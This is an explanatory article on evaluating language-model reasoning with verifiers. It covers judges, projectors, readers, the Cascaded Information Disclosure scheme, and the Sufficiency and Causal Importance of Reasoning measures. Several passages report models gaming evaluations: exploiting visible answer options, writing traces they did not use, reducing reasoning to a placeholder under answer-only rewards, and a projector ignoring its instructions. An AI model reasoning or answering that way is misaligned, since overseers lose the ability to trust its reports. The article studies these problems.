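# Using a verifier model or a checker to evaluate a language model's reasoning

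## Why the final answer is not enough, and what a verifier does

Verifier-based evaluation uses a second model or a program, called the verifier, to check the reasoning a language model writes on the way to an answer. The model being tested is the solver, and its written reasoning is the trace. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, compare only the solver's final answer with a reference answer and report the share that match. Most of the evidence on verifiers comes from mathematics and science, where researchers have the right answers in advance and can test the verifier too.

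A matching answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks. Take a problem from GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The reference answer is 6, and a solver might produce any of these outputs:

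| Output | Trace | Answer line | Reasoning | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | sound | right |
| B | 4 batches, 2 dozen; 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | flawed | right |
| C | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 96 | sound, then a copying slip | wrong |
| D | 4 × 2 = 8 cookies; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | flawed | wrong |

Answer accuracy gives A and B full marks and C and D none. But B's method makes no sense and reaches 6 by coincidence. With six batches instead of four, it would give 8, when the right answer is 9. C contains the same derivation as A, but the solver copied the wrong number onto the answer line. A scoring program that looks for the exact string "6" would also reject "half a dozen". Besides coincidence, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists memorised answers and errors that cancel as ways flawed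 reasoning can reach a correct answer.

Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026), in *TPS-CalcBench*, counted how often right and wrong answers came with good or poor working in calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. They compared each result with the reference value and had a language model mark the working against an eight-part rubric, with a pass mark of 70 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a right answer with good working on 68.4 percent of items, a right answer with poor working on 12.6 percent, a wrong answer with good working on 6.3 percent, and a wrong answer with poor working on 12.7 percent. If they had checked only the answers, it would have scored 81 percent. "Poor working" is a broad category, since the rubric also takes marks off for unstated assumptions and weak presentation, but it includes some clear errors in reasoning. For example, when asked to prove that certain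 aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds, GPT-5.2 reached the expected conclusion with a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds.

How often right answers come with flawed reasoning depends on what counts as a flaw. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 traces that three leading models wrote for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the traces, two language models separately debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 traces with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. In eight of those, the mistake was in an exploratory branch or the solver repaired it later. Seven involved side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to affect the conclusion.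 Only two traces needed the false step to reach the answer. One of them concerned which property of a violin changes when a mute goes on the bridge, and in which direction. The solver argued that an amplitude falls, but the question was about a frequency, which also falls. So 16 percent of the right answers had flawed reasoning if any false statement counts, but only about 1 percent did if the answer must depend on the false statement.

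The share of correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning rises when the model is weaker or the answer is easier to guess. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested the small model Llama-2 7B on yes/no questions, where random guessing is right half the time. It answered 59 percent correctly, and only 19 percent of those correct answers came with valid reasoning.

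Case C includes more than copying slips, because the reference answer may be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found a wrong or physically defective reference answer in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, traced 63 percent of the error cases it examined to the benchmark materials. In many of these cases, the model had solved the problem correctly.

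The final answer is still some evidence of how good the reasoning is. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models flagged an average of 4.86 defects per trace when the solver's answer to a competition problem was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. But these averages don't show B and C.

### From ranking answers to grading steps

Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, built their verifier to get more right answers out of a model, not to evaluate its reasoning. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched, and trained a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. At test time the solver wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved performance about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Their labelling would count output B as correct, a flaw that Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged.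 Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, therefore asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. They reported "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains a wrong step, and reduced it to 3.4 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the best earlier system. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scaled the idea up to 800,000 human labels, each marking a step positive, negative or neutral. A verifier trained on such labels, called a process reward model, gives every step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, and their verifier was better at picking right answers than one trained on answer labels.

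Prompted judges need no special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to compare two answers, grade one, or grade with a reference solution. In 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 3 when it included a reference solution.

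Much of the work since then has tried to avoid human step labels, which are expensive. One method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) traces to Math-Shepherd, has a model continue many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer, so the score still depends on the final answer. Other researchers train step verifiers with formal verification tools, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), or have the verifier write a critique before it gives a score. Verifiers have also become part of model training. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from people judging each output to reusable verifiers, including answer-matching rules, test suites for code and language-model judges, whose scores serve as the model's training reward.

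### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

The word "verifier" is used for both judges and checkers. A judge is a language model that gives a verdict or grade on a reasoning trace. A checker is a program, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, that computes whether a step or result is right.

A projector turns a trace into something a program can score, such as an option letter or a runnable formula. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) use a projector after an "ideation stage", in which the solver reasons without the answer options or the actual numbers. A reader is a model that tries to answer the question from another model's trace, to test what the trace conveys. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) delete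 the stated answer from the trace, then compare the reader's answers when it is and isn't shown the question.

| Verifier | Question | Trace | Answer options | Reference answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer matching, for comparison | no | answer line only | no | yes | right or wrong |
| Verifier trained on answer labels (Cobbe and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no | probability that the solution is correct |
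| Process reward model (Lightman and colleagues) | yes | yes, step by step | no | no | probability for each step |
| Judge without the reference (Yeadon and colleagues) | yes | yes, in numbered steps | no | no | error or no error, first false step, confidence |
| Judge with the reference (Yeadon and colleagues) | yes | yes, in numbered steps | no | yes | the same |
| Projector, multiple choice (Yan and colleagues) | no | yes | yes | no | an option letter |
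| Projector, word problems (Yan and colleagues) | no | yes | no; numbers enter when the code runs | no | a formula as code |
| Reader (Yu and colleagues) | in one of two runs | yes, minus the answer | no | no | an answer |
| Checker | depends on the tool | a step or result in code or formal notation | no | sometimes | a computed value, or pass or fail |

Small differences between these rows change what a score means. A judge that has the reference answer can reject output D because 0.5 is not 6, and accept output B because its answer matches, without checking the working in either. A capable reader that has the question can solve the cookie problem itself and return 6 whatever the trace contains. A projector without the question is less able to do that, but it also cannot detect a misreading of the problem in the trace.

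### Scoring the verifier

A verifier can go wrong by rejecting good solutions or by accepting bad ones, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 80 are correct. A verifier accepts 76 of the 80 and rejects 8 of the other 20. Its TPR is 76/80 = 0.95 and its TNR is 8/20 = 0.40, so its balanced accuracy is 0.675. Its plain accuracy is higher, at 84 percent, but a verifier that accepted every solution would reach 80 percent while having a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

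The opposite habit is just as uninformative. One of the eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rejected 97.2 percent of the flawed traces when it had no reference answer. It accepted only 7.8 percent of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.525. The best of the eight, Anthropic's Fable 5, had a TNR of 0.726 and a TPR of 0.961, which average to 0.844. (Yeadon and colleagues treat an error as the thing to detect, so their "sensitivity" is TNR and their "specificity" is TPR.)

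Both rates also depend on the meaning of "correct". A verifier that accepts output B is right if the labels come from the final answer and wrong if they come from the steps. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how a rule would score if it ignored the reasoning and rejected a trace exactly when its final answer differed from the reference. On their data, the rule rejects all 83 traces with wrong answers and accepts every clean trace, but it also accepts all 24 traces that have a right answer and a false step. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than any of the eight judges achieved without the reference.

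### Three questions about a trace

Evaluating a solver's reasoning involves three separate questions: whether its stated conclusion is right, whether its steps support that conclusion, and whether it actually used those steps to get there. People easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

The first two differ in B and C. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that correct reasoning often implies a correct answer, but incorrect reasoning does not imply an incorrect one. "Support" also covers several properties. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish whether a step is true to the information in the question, whether it contains no errors of its own, and whether earlier steps supply what it needs. They treat utility, or whether the step helps to reach the right answer,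 as separate from all three. The Math-Shepherd method measures utility, so a false step can get a good score if the solver still tends to reach the right answer after it.

The third question is about the solver, and reading the trace cannot settle it. A solver that had memorised the answer to Beth's problem could write output A word for word without using those steps to reach the answer. Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean that the solver did rely on the steps it wrote, but Lee and Hockenmaier found the word also used for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which belongs under the second question.

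To examine the third, Yu and colleagues intervened on the solver. They cut its trace off at successive points, made it answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its eventual answer differed from the probability with the full trace. Their measure of causal importance is the average difference over all the cut-off points, and zero means the trace made no difference. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, which need not be among the 19. Where the trace mattered little and a reader could get little from it, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well.

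That experiment needs control over the solver and access to its probabilities. Judges, projectors, readers and checkers mostly work from the finished text, so most verifier-based methods address only the first two questions.

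## Turning a trace into an answer that can be scored

A judge scores a trace by giving an opinion of it. Yan and colleagues wanted to score free-form reasoning automatically, as an ordinary benchmark does. Their scheme, Cascaded Information Disclosure, reveals the question in stages. The solver reasons without seeing the answer options or the numbers. The projector then receives these along with the trace and produces an answer, which a program compares with the reference answer.

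A good reason to hide the options is that a solver that sees them can rule some out, or work backwards from one that looks likely. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could read the options before reasoning than when they had to answer in free text. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gap, because nearly every model still did better with the options after the researchers added the benefit of random guessing to the free-text scores.

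Yan and colleagues also started from a conjecture in teaching research that people give more detailed reasoning when a question is split into a series of leading questions. They expected the same of language models.

### Splitting the question

The general scheme allows any number of stages. Yan and colleagues rewrite the question Q in a more general form, Q̄, and split it into n parts that don't overlap, Q̄₁ to Q̄ₙ. At each stage a model receives one part of the question and the response from the stage before:

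R₁ = M₁(Q̄₁)

Rᵢ = Mᵢ(Q̄ᵢ, Rᵢ₋₁) for i = 2, …, n

A(Q) = Rₙ

Mᵢ is the model at stage i, Rᵢ is its response, and A(Q) is the final answer. No stage has access to the earlier parts of the question, so anything a later stage needs from those parts must be in the previous response. Yan and colleagues argue that this restriction leads the solver to write out its reasoning in full. All their experiments use two stages. The solver writes R₁ in the ideation stage, and the projector then produces R₂.

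In the multiple-choice version, Q̄₁ is the question without its options, and Q̄₂ is the list of options. The solver is told in its prompt that another AI, the projector, will choose an option based on the solver's reasoning. The solver must not quote or paraphrase the question, because a projector that could read the question might solve it. The projector is told not to solve the question again, but to pick the option closest to the trace's conclusion, even if the match is poor. If the options are numbers, it must convert everything to the same units and pick the nearest value.

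The word-problem version hides the names and numbers. It uses templates from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), who made them by hand from 100 GSM8K test questions. They replaced names and quantities with variables and recorded which values each variable can take. The solver receives a template and has to produce a general formula. The projector rewrites the formula as a Python expression, and a program runs it with the numbers from the original question.

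Yan and colleagues compare four types of projector:

- **Self-projector:** the solver itself, in a separate step.
- **Open-weight projector:** Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.
- **Closed frontier projector:** OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- **Rule-based projector:** a program with no language model. For multiple choice it picks the option with the highest BLEU score, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. For word problems it extracts the formula from the solver's answer line and tries to run it.

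### A word problem and a multiple-choice question

In one GSM8K problem, Brett is 14, and in four years his sister Angela will be three times as old as Brett is now. The task is to find Angela's present age, and the reference answer is 38. In the template, Brett's age becomes *age1*, the four years become *years* and the multiple becomes *mult*. Google's Gemma 2-9B set up the equation "Angela's age + *years* = *mult* × *age1*" and solved it. The cleaned-up expression was (*mult* × *age1*) − *years*, which with the original numbers gives 3 × 14 − 4 = 38. A solver that mistakenly tripled the age Brett will be in four years would have produced a formula that gives 50.

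The same model gave no answer to the ordinary version of this problem. It restated the question several times and offered to help with anything else.

ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, includes a multiple-choice question about which of these is not part of an atom: an isotope, a proton, the nucleus or an electron. With the options shown, Phi-4 went through them one by one and correctly chose the isotope. With the options hidden, it described protons, neutrons and electrons, then concluded that "a molecule, ion, nucleus, quark, or photon" is not part of an atom, although it had written a few lines earlier that the nucleus is. The projector chose the nucleus, which was in the trace's conclusion. The isotope did not appear anywhere in the trace.

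Yan and colleagues count this as a success because the projected answer exposed a real error that standard scoring had missed. But the question is poor because it asks "which of these" without listing the options. If Phi-4 had answered only "a molecule", it would have been right, but the projector would have had nothing to match that answer to.

### Standard scores and projected scores

The table gives each solver's standard score, followed by its score when it acts as its own projector, both as percentages. GPQA-Main has 448 graduate-level science questions, and GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of 198.

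| Solver | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-Main | 100 GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.5 → 80.4 | 20.7 → 31.8 | 23.7 → 28.3 | 32 → 40 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 90.4 → 84.6 | 30.3 → 31.3 | 32.4 → 30.6 | 21 → 70 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 87.2 → 82.8 | 32.3 → 30.3 | 31.0 → 31.9 | 76 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 92.1 → 88.8 | 41.4 → 40.4 | 38.2 → 36.2 | 80 → 85 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.7 → 90.8 | 58.1 → 51.5 | 52.9 → 45.3 | 52 → 91 |
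| Qwen 2.5-32B | 93.3 → 91.0 | 47.0 → 42.4 | 43.1 → 41.5 | 87 → 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 68.7 → 62.1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | – | 72.7 → 67.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | – | 64.1 → 71.7 | – | – |

The last three rows appear only in the conference version of the paper. Yan and colleagues added them to show that the scheme is also a harder test for frontier models, and cite the lower accuracy as evidence. Accuracy does fall for GPT-4.1, by 13 questions out of 198, and for DeepSeek V3.1 without reasoning, by 10. But it rises by 7.6 points for DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning, which contradicts the claim.

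That rise is probably a misprint. The paper's main table gives 64.14 percent as this solver's standard score and 76.77 percent as the share of its own traces that it judged correct, but an appendix table gives 64.14 percent for that share. The two tables agree for the other two solvers. If the two figures in the main table were swapped, the standard score is 76.77 percent and the projected score is about five points lower, in line with the other two solvers. DeepSeek reports that the model scores 80.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning and 74.9 percent without, so it would be odd for the standard score to drop when reasoning is on.

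A real rise is possible, though. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models scored higher on questions about story characters' beliefs when the options were removed, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. When the options were present, the reasoning models often tried to justify one of them instead of working through the story.

A harder test alone doesn't explain the open-weight solvers' scores either. All six drop on ARC-Challenge, but Llama gains 11 points on GPQA-Diamond and most solvers gain on GSM8K. Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to the missing information and the gains to better reasoning, which they say the scheme brings out particularly in smaller models. Both effects are plausible, but together they could explain a change in either direction, so the scores alone can't confirm either one. The evidence for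 better traces is a handful of examples that the researchers read themselves.

### The jump on GSM8K

Gemma 2-9B gains the most, rising from 21 percent to 70 percent when it is its own projector and to 74 percent when Phi-4 is the projector. Yan and colleagues present this as their main example of ability that standard scoring misses. They add that replacing numbers with variables should make the problems harder, which makes a gain stronger evidence.

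A low baseline could produce the same jump. For GSM8K, Yan and colleagues took the standard scores from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program. They say it doesn't apply chat templates, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Models trained for conversation rely on this formatting. On GPQA-Diamond, the program could not find an answer in 89 percent of Phi-4's outputs, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the missing template. To fix this, they wrote their own standard test for the multiple-choice sets, but they kept the program for GSM8K.

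Mirzadeh and colleagues had already tested the conversational version of Gemma 2-9B on the same 100 problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 87 percent. The prompts differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model could evidently solve most of these problems with ordinary numbers, and 87 percent is higher than either projected score. Phi-4's baseline of 52 percent also looks suspicious, because the older Phi-3-medium scored 89 percent in Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests.

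Unreadable answers can't fully explain the jump. Yan and colleagues list a parsing failure rate of only 2.55 percent for Gemma in this baseline, so the program found some answer in most outputs. But a missing template can also make a model write nonsense, as Gemma did with Brett and Angela. Rerunning the baseline with the template would show how much of the jump remains.

### The checks

To test the projectors separately from the solvers, Yan and colleagues replaced the solver's trace with the expert explanation that comes with each GPQA question. Six models acted as both projectors and judges. On GPQA-Main, the projectors picked the right option for 95.5 to 99.3 percent of the explanations. As judges, the same models accepted 65.6 to 97.3 percent of the explanations with the reference answer and 25.0 to 83.5 percent without it.

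Yan and colleagues' test shows that projectors rarely lose a right conclusion when an expert has written the explanation. It is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that projectors are nearly flawless and judges unreliable. All the explanations are correct, so the test measures only the true positive rate, and a judge that accepted everything would score 100 percent. Yan and colleagues did not test the projectors on expert explanations with a mistake in the middle. Most of the gap between projectors and judges also comes from two small judge models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, while the other four judges each accepted at least 92.4 percent of the explanations. The judges also had a stricter task. They had to check whether the trace covered every aspect of the question and justified its assumptions, so a judge could follow its instructions and still reject a correct but terse explanation.

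Comparing Phi-4 with rule-based projectors tests whether the second stage needs a language model. On GPQA-Diamond, Phi-4 beat word matching by 6 to 17 points for five of the six solvers and trailed by one point for Gemma. On the word problems, Phi-4 beat the rule-based program by 9 to 22 points for four solvers and tied for the other two. The program's main difficulty was formulas that wouldn't run, which made up 16 to 47 percent of the outputs from those four solvers.

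This comparison also helps to address the worry that a language-model projector might raise GSM8K scores by repairing the solver's mathematics. With the rule-based projector, which can't repair anything, Gemma still scored 59 percent and Phi-4 scored 91 percent. Most of their improvement over the baseline therefore came from what the solvers wrote.

Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options. Yan and colleagues rewrote the GPQA-Diamond questions by hand so that each could stand alone, then ran the scheme again with Phi-4 as the projector. The changes in solvers' scores ranged from a 5.6-point fall for Qwen 2.5-14B to a 3.5-point rise for Gemma and Phi-4. Yan and colleagues call these differences small and conclude that nobody needs to rewrite existing benchmarks by hand. That seems fair on average, but for a single solver, 5.6 points is about as large as the falls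 they report for the frontier models.

Yan and colleagues also argue that splitting the work in two removes formatting errors, because the solver no longer has to reason and follow strict output rules at once. They report zero parsing failures, but their appendix lists a few exceptions, the largest being the 10 percent of Llama's GSM8K outputs that the projector could not turn into valid Python. Failures did become much rarer, which matters for interpreting the gains. Even with the researchers' improved standard test, 29.3 percent of Llama's GPQA-Diamond outputs contained no readable answer. Llama scored 20.7 percent overall, or about 29 percent on the readable outputs alone. Its projected score was 31.8 percent. If the unreadable outputs were about as good as the others, formatting explains most of Llama's 11-point gain. On GPQA-Main, the same calculation gives 32 percent, higher than the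 projected 28.3.

The scheme runs a model twice, so the extra computation alone might improve the answers. As a control, Yan and colleagues had each solver answer the full question, then reconsider the question with its first response in view. On GPQA-Diamond, this self-reflection lowered the scores of five solvers by 1.0 to 2.5 points and raised Phi-4's by 1.0. Llama lost 2.5 points from self-reflection and gained 11.1 from the scheme, so a second pass does not explain its gain. But the control covers only the GPQA questions, and the biggest gains are on GSM8K.

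### What the projected score credits

Yan and colleagues present the scheme as a direct evaluation of problem-solving, in which the quality of the trace affects the final answer. But the projector is instructed to compare the options with the trace's conclusions, not to check the steps, which it often couldn't do anyway because it isn't given the question. A trace that reaches the right conclusion through a false step therefore gets full marks, as it would under ordinary answer matching.

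This objection is weaker for word problems, because the conclusion is a formula that contains most of the method. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a sound solver would write "batches × dozens × 12 ÷ people", and leaving out the 12 would change the result. But Yan and colleagues run each formula only with the original problem's numbers, so the nonsensical formula "batches + dozens", the method in output B, would pass. A solver that can't see the numbers is less likely to arrive at such a formula, and testing with a second set of numbers would show that it is wrong. The templates make it easy to generate more sets, and Mirzadeh and colleagues used them to produce 50 versions of every problem.

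Correct reasoning can also be marked wrong. One GPQA question lists four operators that describe how noise disturbs a quantum bit, and asks for a formula for the disturbed state. Qwen 2.5-7B checked that the operators satisfy a required identity and wrote the state as a sum of four terms, but did not multiply them out. Yan and colleagues describe this trace as correct from start to finish. Phi-4, as the projector, went beyond its instructions and did the missing algebra itself. It found the coefficients 1 − 3*p*/4, *p*/4, *p*/4 and *p*/4, where *p* measures the strength of the noise. None of the options had these coefficients, so Phi-4 noted the mismatch and chose the one with 1 − *p*, *p*/4, *p*/4 and *p*/4. That option can't be right, because its coefficients add up to 1 − *p*/4 and those of a valid formula must add up to 1. Another option, with 1 − *p*, *p*/3, *p*/3 and *p*/3, does add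 up to 1 and describes the same noise with *p* defined differently.

Forcing the projector to choose lets some wrong conclusions score as well. Suppose that a share *t* of the traces reach the right conclusion, and that the projector picks at random among four options for the rest. The expected score is then

*t* + (1 − *t*)/4

When GPT-4.1 judged its own traces, it passed 50.5 percent of them. Substituting that for *t* gives 62.9 percent, close to the projected score of 62.1. For DeepSeek V3.1, the same calculation gives 64.4 percent without reasoning and 73.1 with it, compared with projected scores of 67.7 and 71.7. The agreement is only suggestive, because wrong conclusions often match a particular wrong option, and Yan and colleagues warn that a judge's pass rate depends on its style and isn't directly comparable with accuracy. A projected score of 62 percent doesn't mean that 62 percent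 of the traces contained the right answer, because projected scores include lucky guesses, as standard multiple-choice scores do.

A projector may also do better than random guessing because the options contain clues. Raman and colleagues gave models the options without the questions, and on ARC every model beat chance by a statistically significant margin. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where chance is 25 percent. Projected scores therefore need a no-trace baseline, which is the projector's score when the trace is empty or irrelevant. Yan and colleagues don't report one. They tell the projector not to solve the question, which limits the problem, but the quantum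 example shows that projectors don't always follow this instruction.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They replaced the correct option in each GPQA-Diamond question with "None of the other choices", which they say makes the questions harder. With Phi-4 as the projector, the scores of the three smallest solvers rose by 4.5 to 6.6 points, probably because the projector now picks the correct option when a solver reaches a wrong conclusion that resembles none of the others.

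Answer matching, the nearest alternative, avoids the forced choice. As Chandak and colleagues describe it, the solver answers in free text and a second model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Their human annotators found only 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions specific enough to have a single right answer without the options, so the method can't use the rest. On those 126, scores were more than 20 percent lower than with multiple choice, while the frontier models in the projection experiments lost only five to seven points. The solvers and questions differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if projection gives credit for some vague or wrong answers. Projection can use all 198 questions, but like answer matching, it does not check the reasoning steps.

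Yan and colleagues mostly answer other objections. They respond to the charge of subjectivity by pointing out that the projected answer is right or wrong whatever a judge thinks of the prose, and that different projectors agree more closely than different judges do. Both points are about consistency, but a score can be consistent without reflecting the steps. A better defence is that hiding the options or numbers removes some ways of reaching the right answer without solving the problem. A correct conclusion is then stronger evidence of good reasoning than a correct letter on an ordinary multiple-choice test, though still indirect.

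The difference would matter most in training. Yan and colleagues suggest using projected scores to reward models for their intermediate reasoning, so that they learn to follow a verifiable process. But a solver trained this way would earn the same reward for a flawed derivation as for a sound one if both led to the same answer.

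## Testing whether another model can reach the answer from the trace

A projector extracts a trace's conclusion, while a reader is meant to work out the answer from the solver's reasoning. A trace that contains only the right answer should therefore not be enough for a reader, but the reader can copy the answer if it is left in the trace.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often reader models answer correctly only after the answer appears in the trace. They cut traces into ten segments, gave a reader the question with the first segment, then the first two, and so on, and made it answer immediately each time. On problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, 94.5 percent of the readers' first correct answers came only after the right number had appeared in the text they were shown. With whole traces, the readers came within 0.2 percentage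 points of the solvers' accuracy on average, although the weakest reader solved only 16 percent of the problems by itself. The readers could have matched the solvers this closely by copying one number, so the result doesn't show that they followed the solvers' reasoning.

### Sufficiency of Reasoning

Yu and colleagues therefore delete the answer first. Their measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses the question *q*, the trace *t* and the solver's answer *y*:

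t′ = t with every exact copy of y removed

SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ(q, t′) is the reader's answer given the question and the edited trace, and ŷ(t′) is its answer given only the edited trace. If the trace contains everything the answer depends on, adding the question should not change the reader's answer. The reader, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is prompted to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge, and reply "no answer found" if it can't answer.

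In one task, the solver has to find *a* in 91*a* + 101 = 2103. In its trace, Qwen2.5-3B restates the equation, subtracts 101 to get 91*a* = 2002, writes *a* = 2002/91 and gets *a* = 22. If the 22 is deleted, a reader model can still divide 2002 by 91, so it should return 22 with or without the question, and SR is 1.

On a four-by-four sudoku, the same solver wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and block contained every digit once. The grid isn't in the trace, so a reader without the question has nothing to solve. If the reader solves the puzzle when given the question, its two answers differ and SR is 0. The formula has a gap, because a reader that replied "no answer found" both times would also give matching answers and score 1. Vague traces get scores near zero in the experiments, so either Yu and colleagues count such pairs differently or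 the reader usually produces an answer when it has the question, regardless of its prompt.

The formula compares the reader's two answers with each other, not with the reference answer. In the cookie problem, Output D divides 8 cookies among 16 people, so a reader that follows it would answer 0.5 both times and the trace would score 1. A trace can also score 1 when its answer is right but its reasoning is wrong. Yu and colleagues use an example from MATH, a set of competition problems, to show how training made traces clearer and more detailed. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ −|*x*| + 3. This region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The solver instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. They give no SR for this trace, but a reader that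 does the multiplication gets 4.5, and so does one that ignores the trace and solves the problem correctly.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can leave out necessary steps and still score 1, whereas a trace that scores 0 didn't give even a capable reader enough to determine the answer. The reasoning in that trace may still be correct. One solver correctly observed that rotating a matrix by 810 degrees is the same as rotating it by 90, but it didn't copy out the matrix, so only a reader who also had the question could use that observation to answer.

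### Whether the solver used the trace

SR says nothing about whether the solver used its trace. The measure that Yu and colleagues get by cutting the trace short does, and they call it Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let p_k be the probability that the solver gives its answer *y* when it has the question and only the first *k* of the trace's *T* tokens, or word pieces. Then p_T is the probability with the full trace, and

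CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes: the solver gives this answer or a different one. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of a trace and 0.9 throughout the second half, the divergence between the two values is about 0.53, so CIR is about 0.27.

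The two measures can disagree in either direction. A solver that has memorised an answer and then writes out a perfect derivation gets an SR of 1 and a CIR near 0. A solver that relies on cryptic notes can have a high CIR and a low SR.

Because CIR is an average over the whole trace, it also depends on when the solver reaches its answer. If the solver needs only the first tenth of a trace and uses the rest for checking, CIR can't exceed 0.1, even though that first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues interpret a score near zero as a sign that the solver had its answer before writing the trace. This interpretation is plausible for the short, generic traces they print, but less certain for long ones.

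### Training on answers, and training on sufficiency

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzles and exercises with automatic scoring. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several solutions to each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When they rewarded only the final answer, SR fell on 17 tasks and CIR fell on 19. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Among the tasks with smaller improvements, SR fell on 63 percent.

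The most extreme case came from another small model, Llama 3.2-3B. By the end of training, its entire trace for futoshiki, a number puzzle, was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

Answer rewards don't always have this effect. On the hardest level of MATH, the same training raised SR from 0.23 to 0.42, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and accuracy from 11 to 56 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that traces improve when the model can't learn the task without them. Their comparison with models trained to answer without a trace fits this explanation. The trace added about 18 points of accuracy where either measure ended high and gave no advantage where both ended low.

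Both measures had ended near zero on eight tasks. Yu and colleagues changed this outcome by training Qwen2.5-3B to imitate a few good traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They left the final answers out of the traces so that the model would learn how to reason about the tasks, not what to answer.

| Expert traces | SR after training | CIR after training |
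|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.45–0.5 | 0.18–0.28 |
| 64 | about 0.65 | about 0.4 |
| 512 | about 0.75 | about 0.4 |

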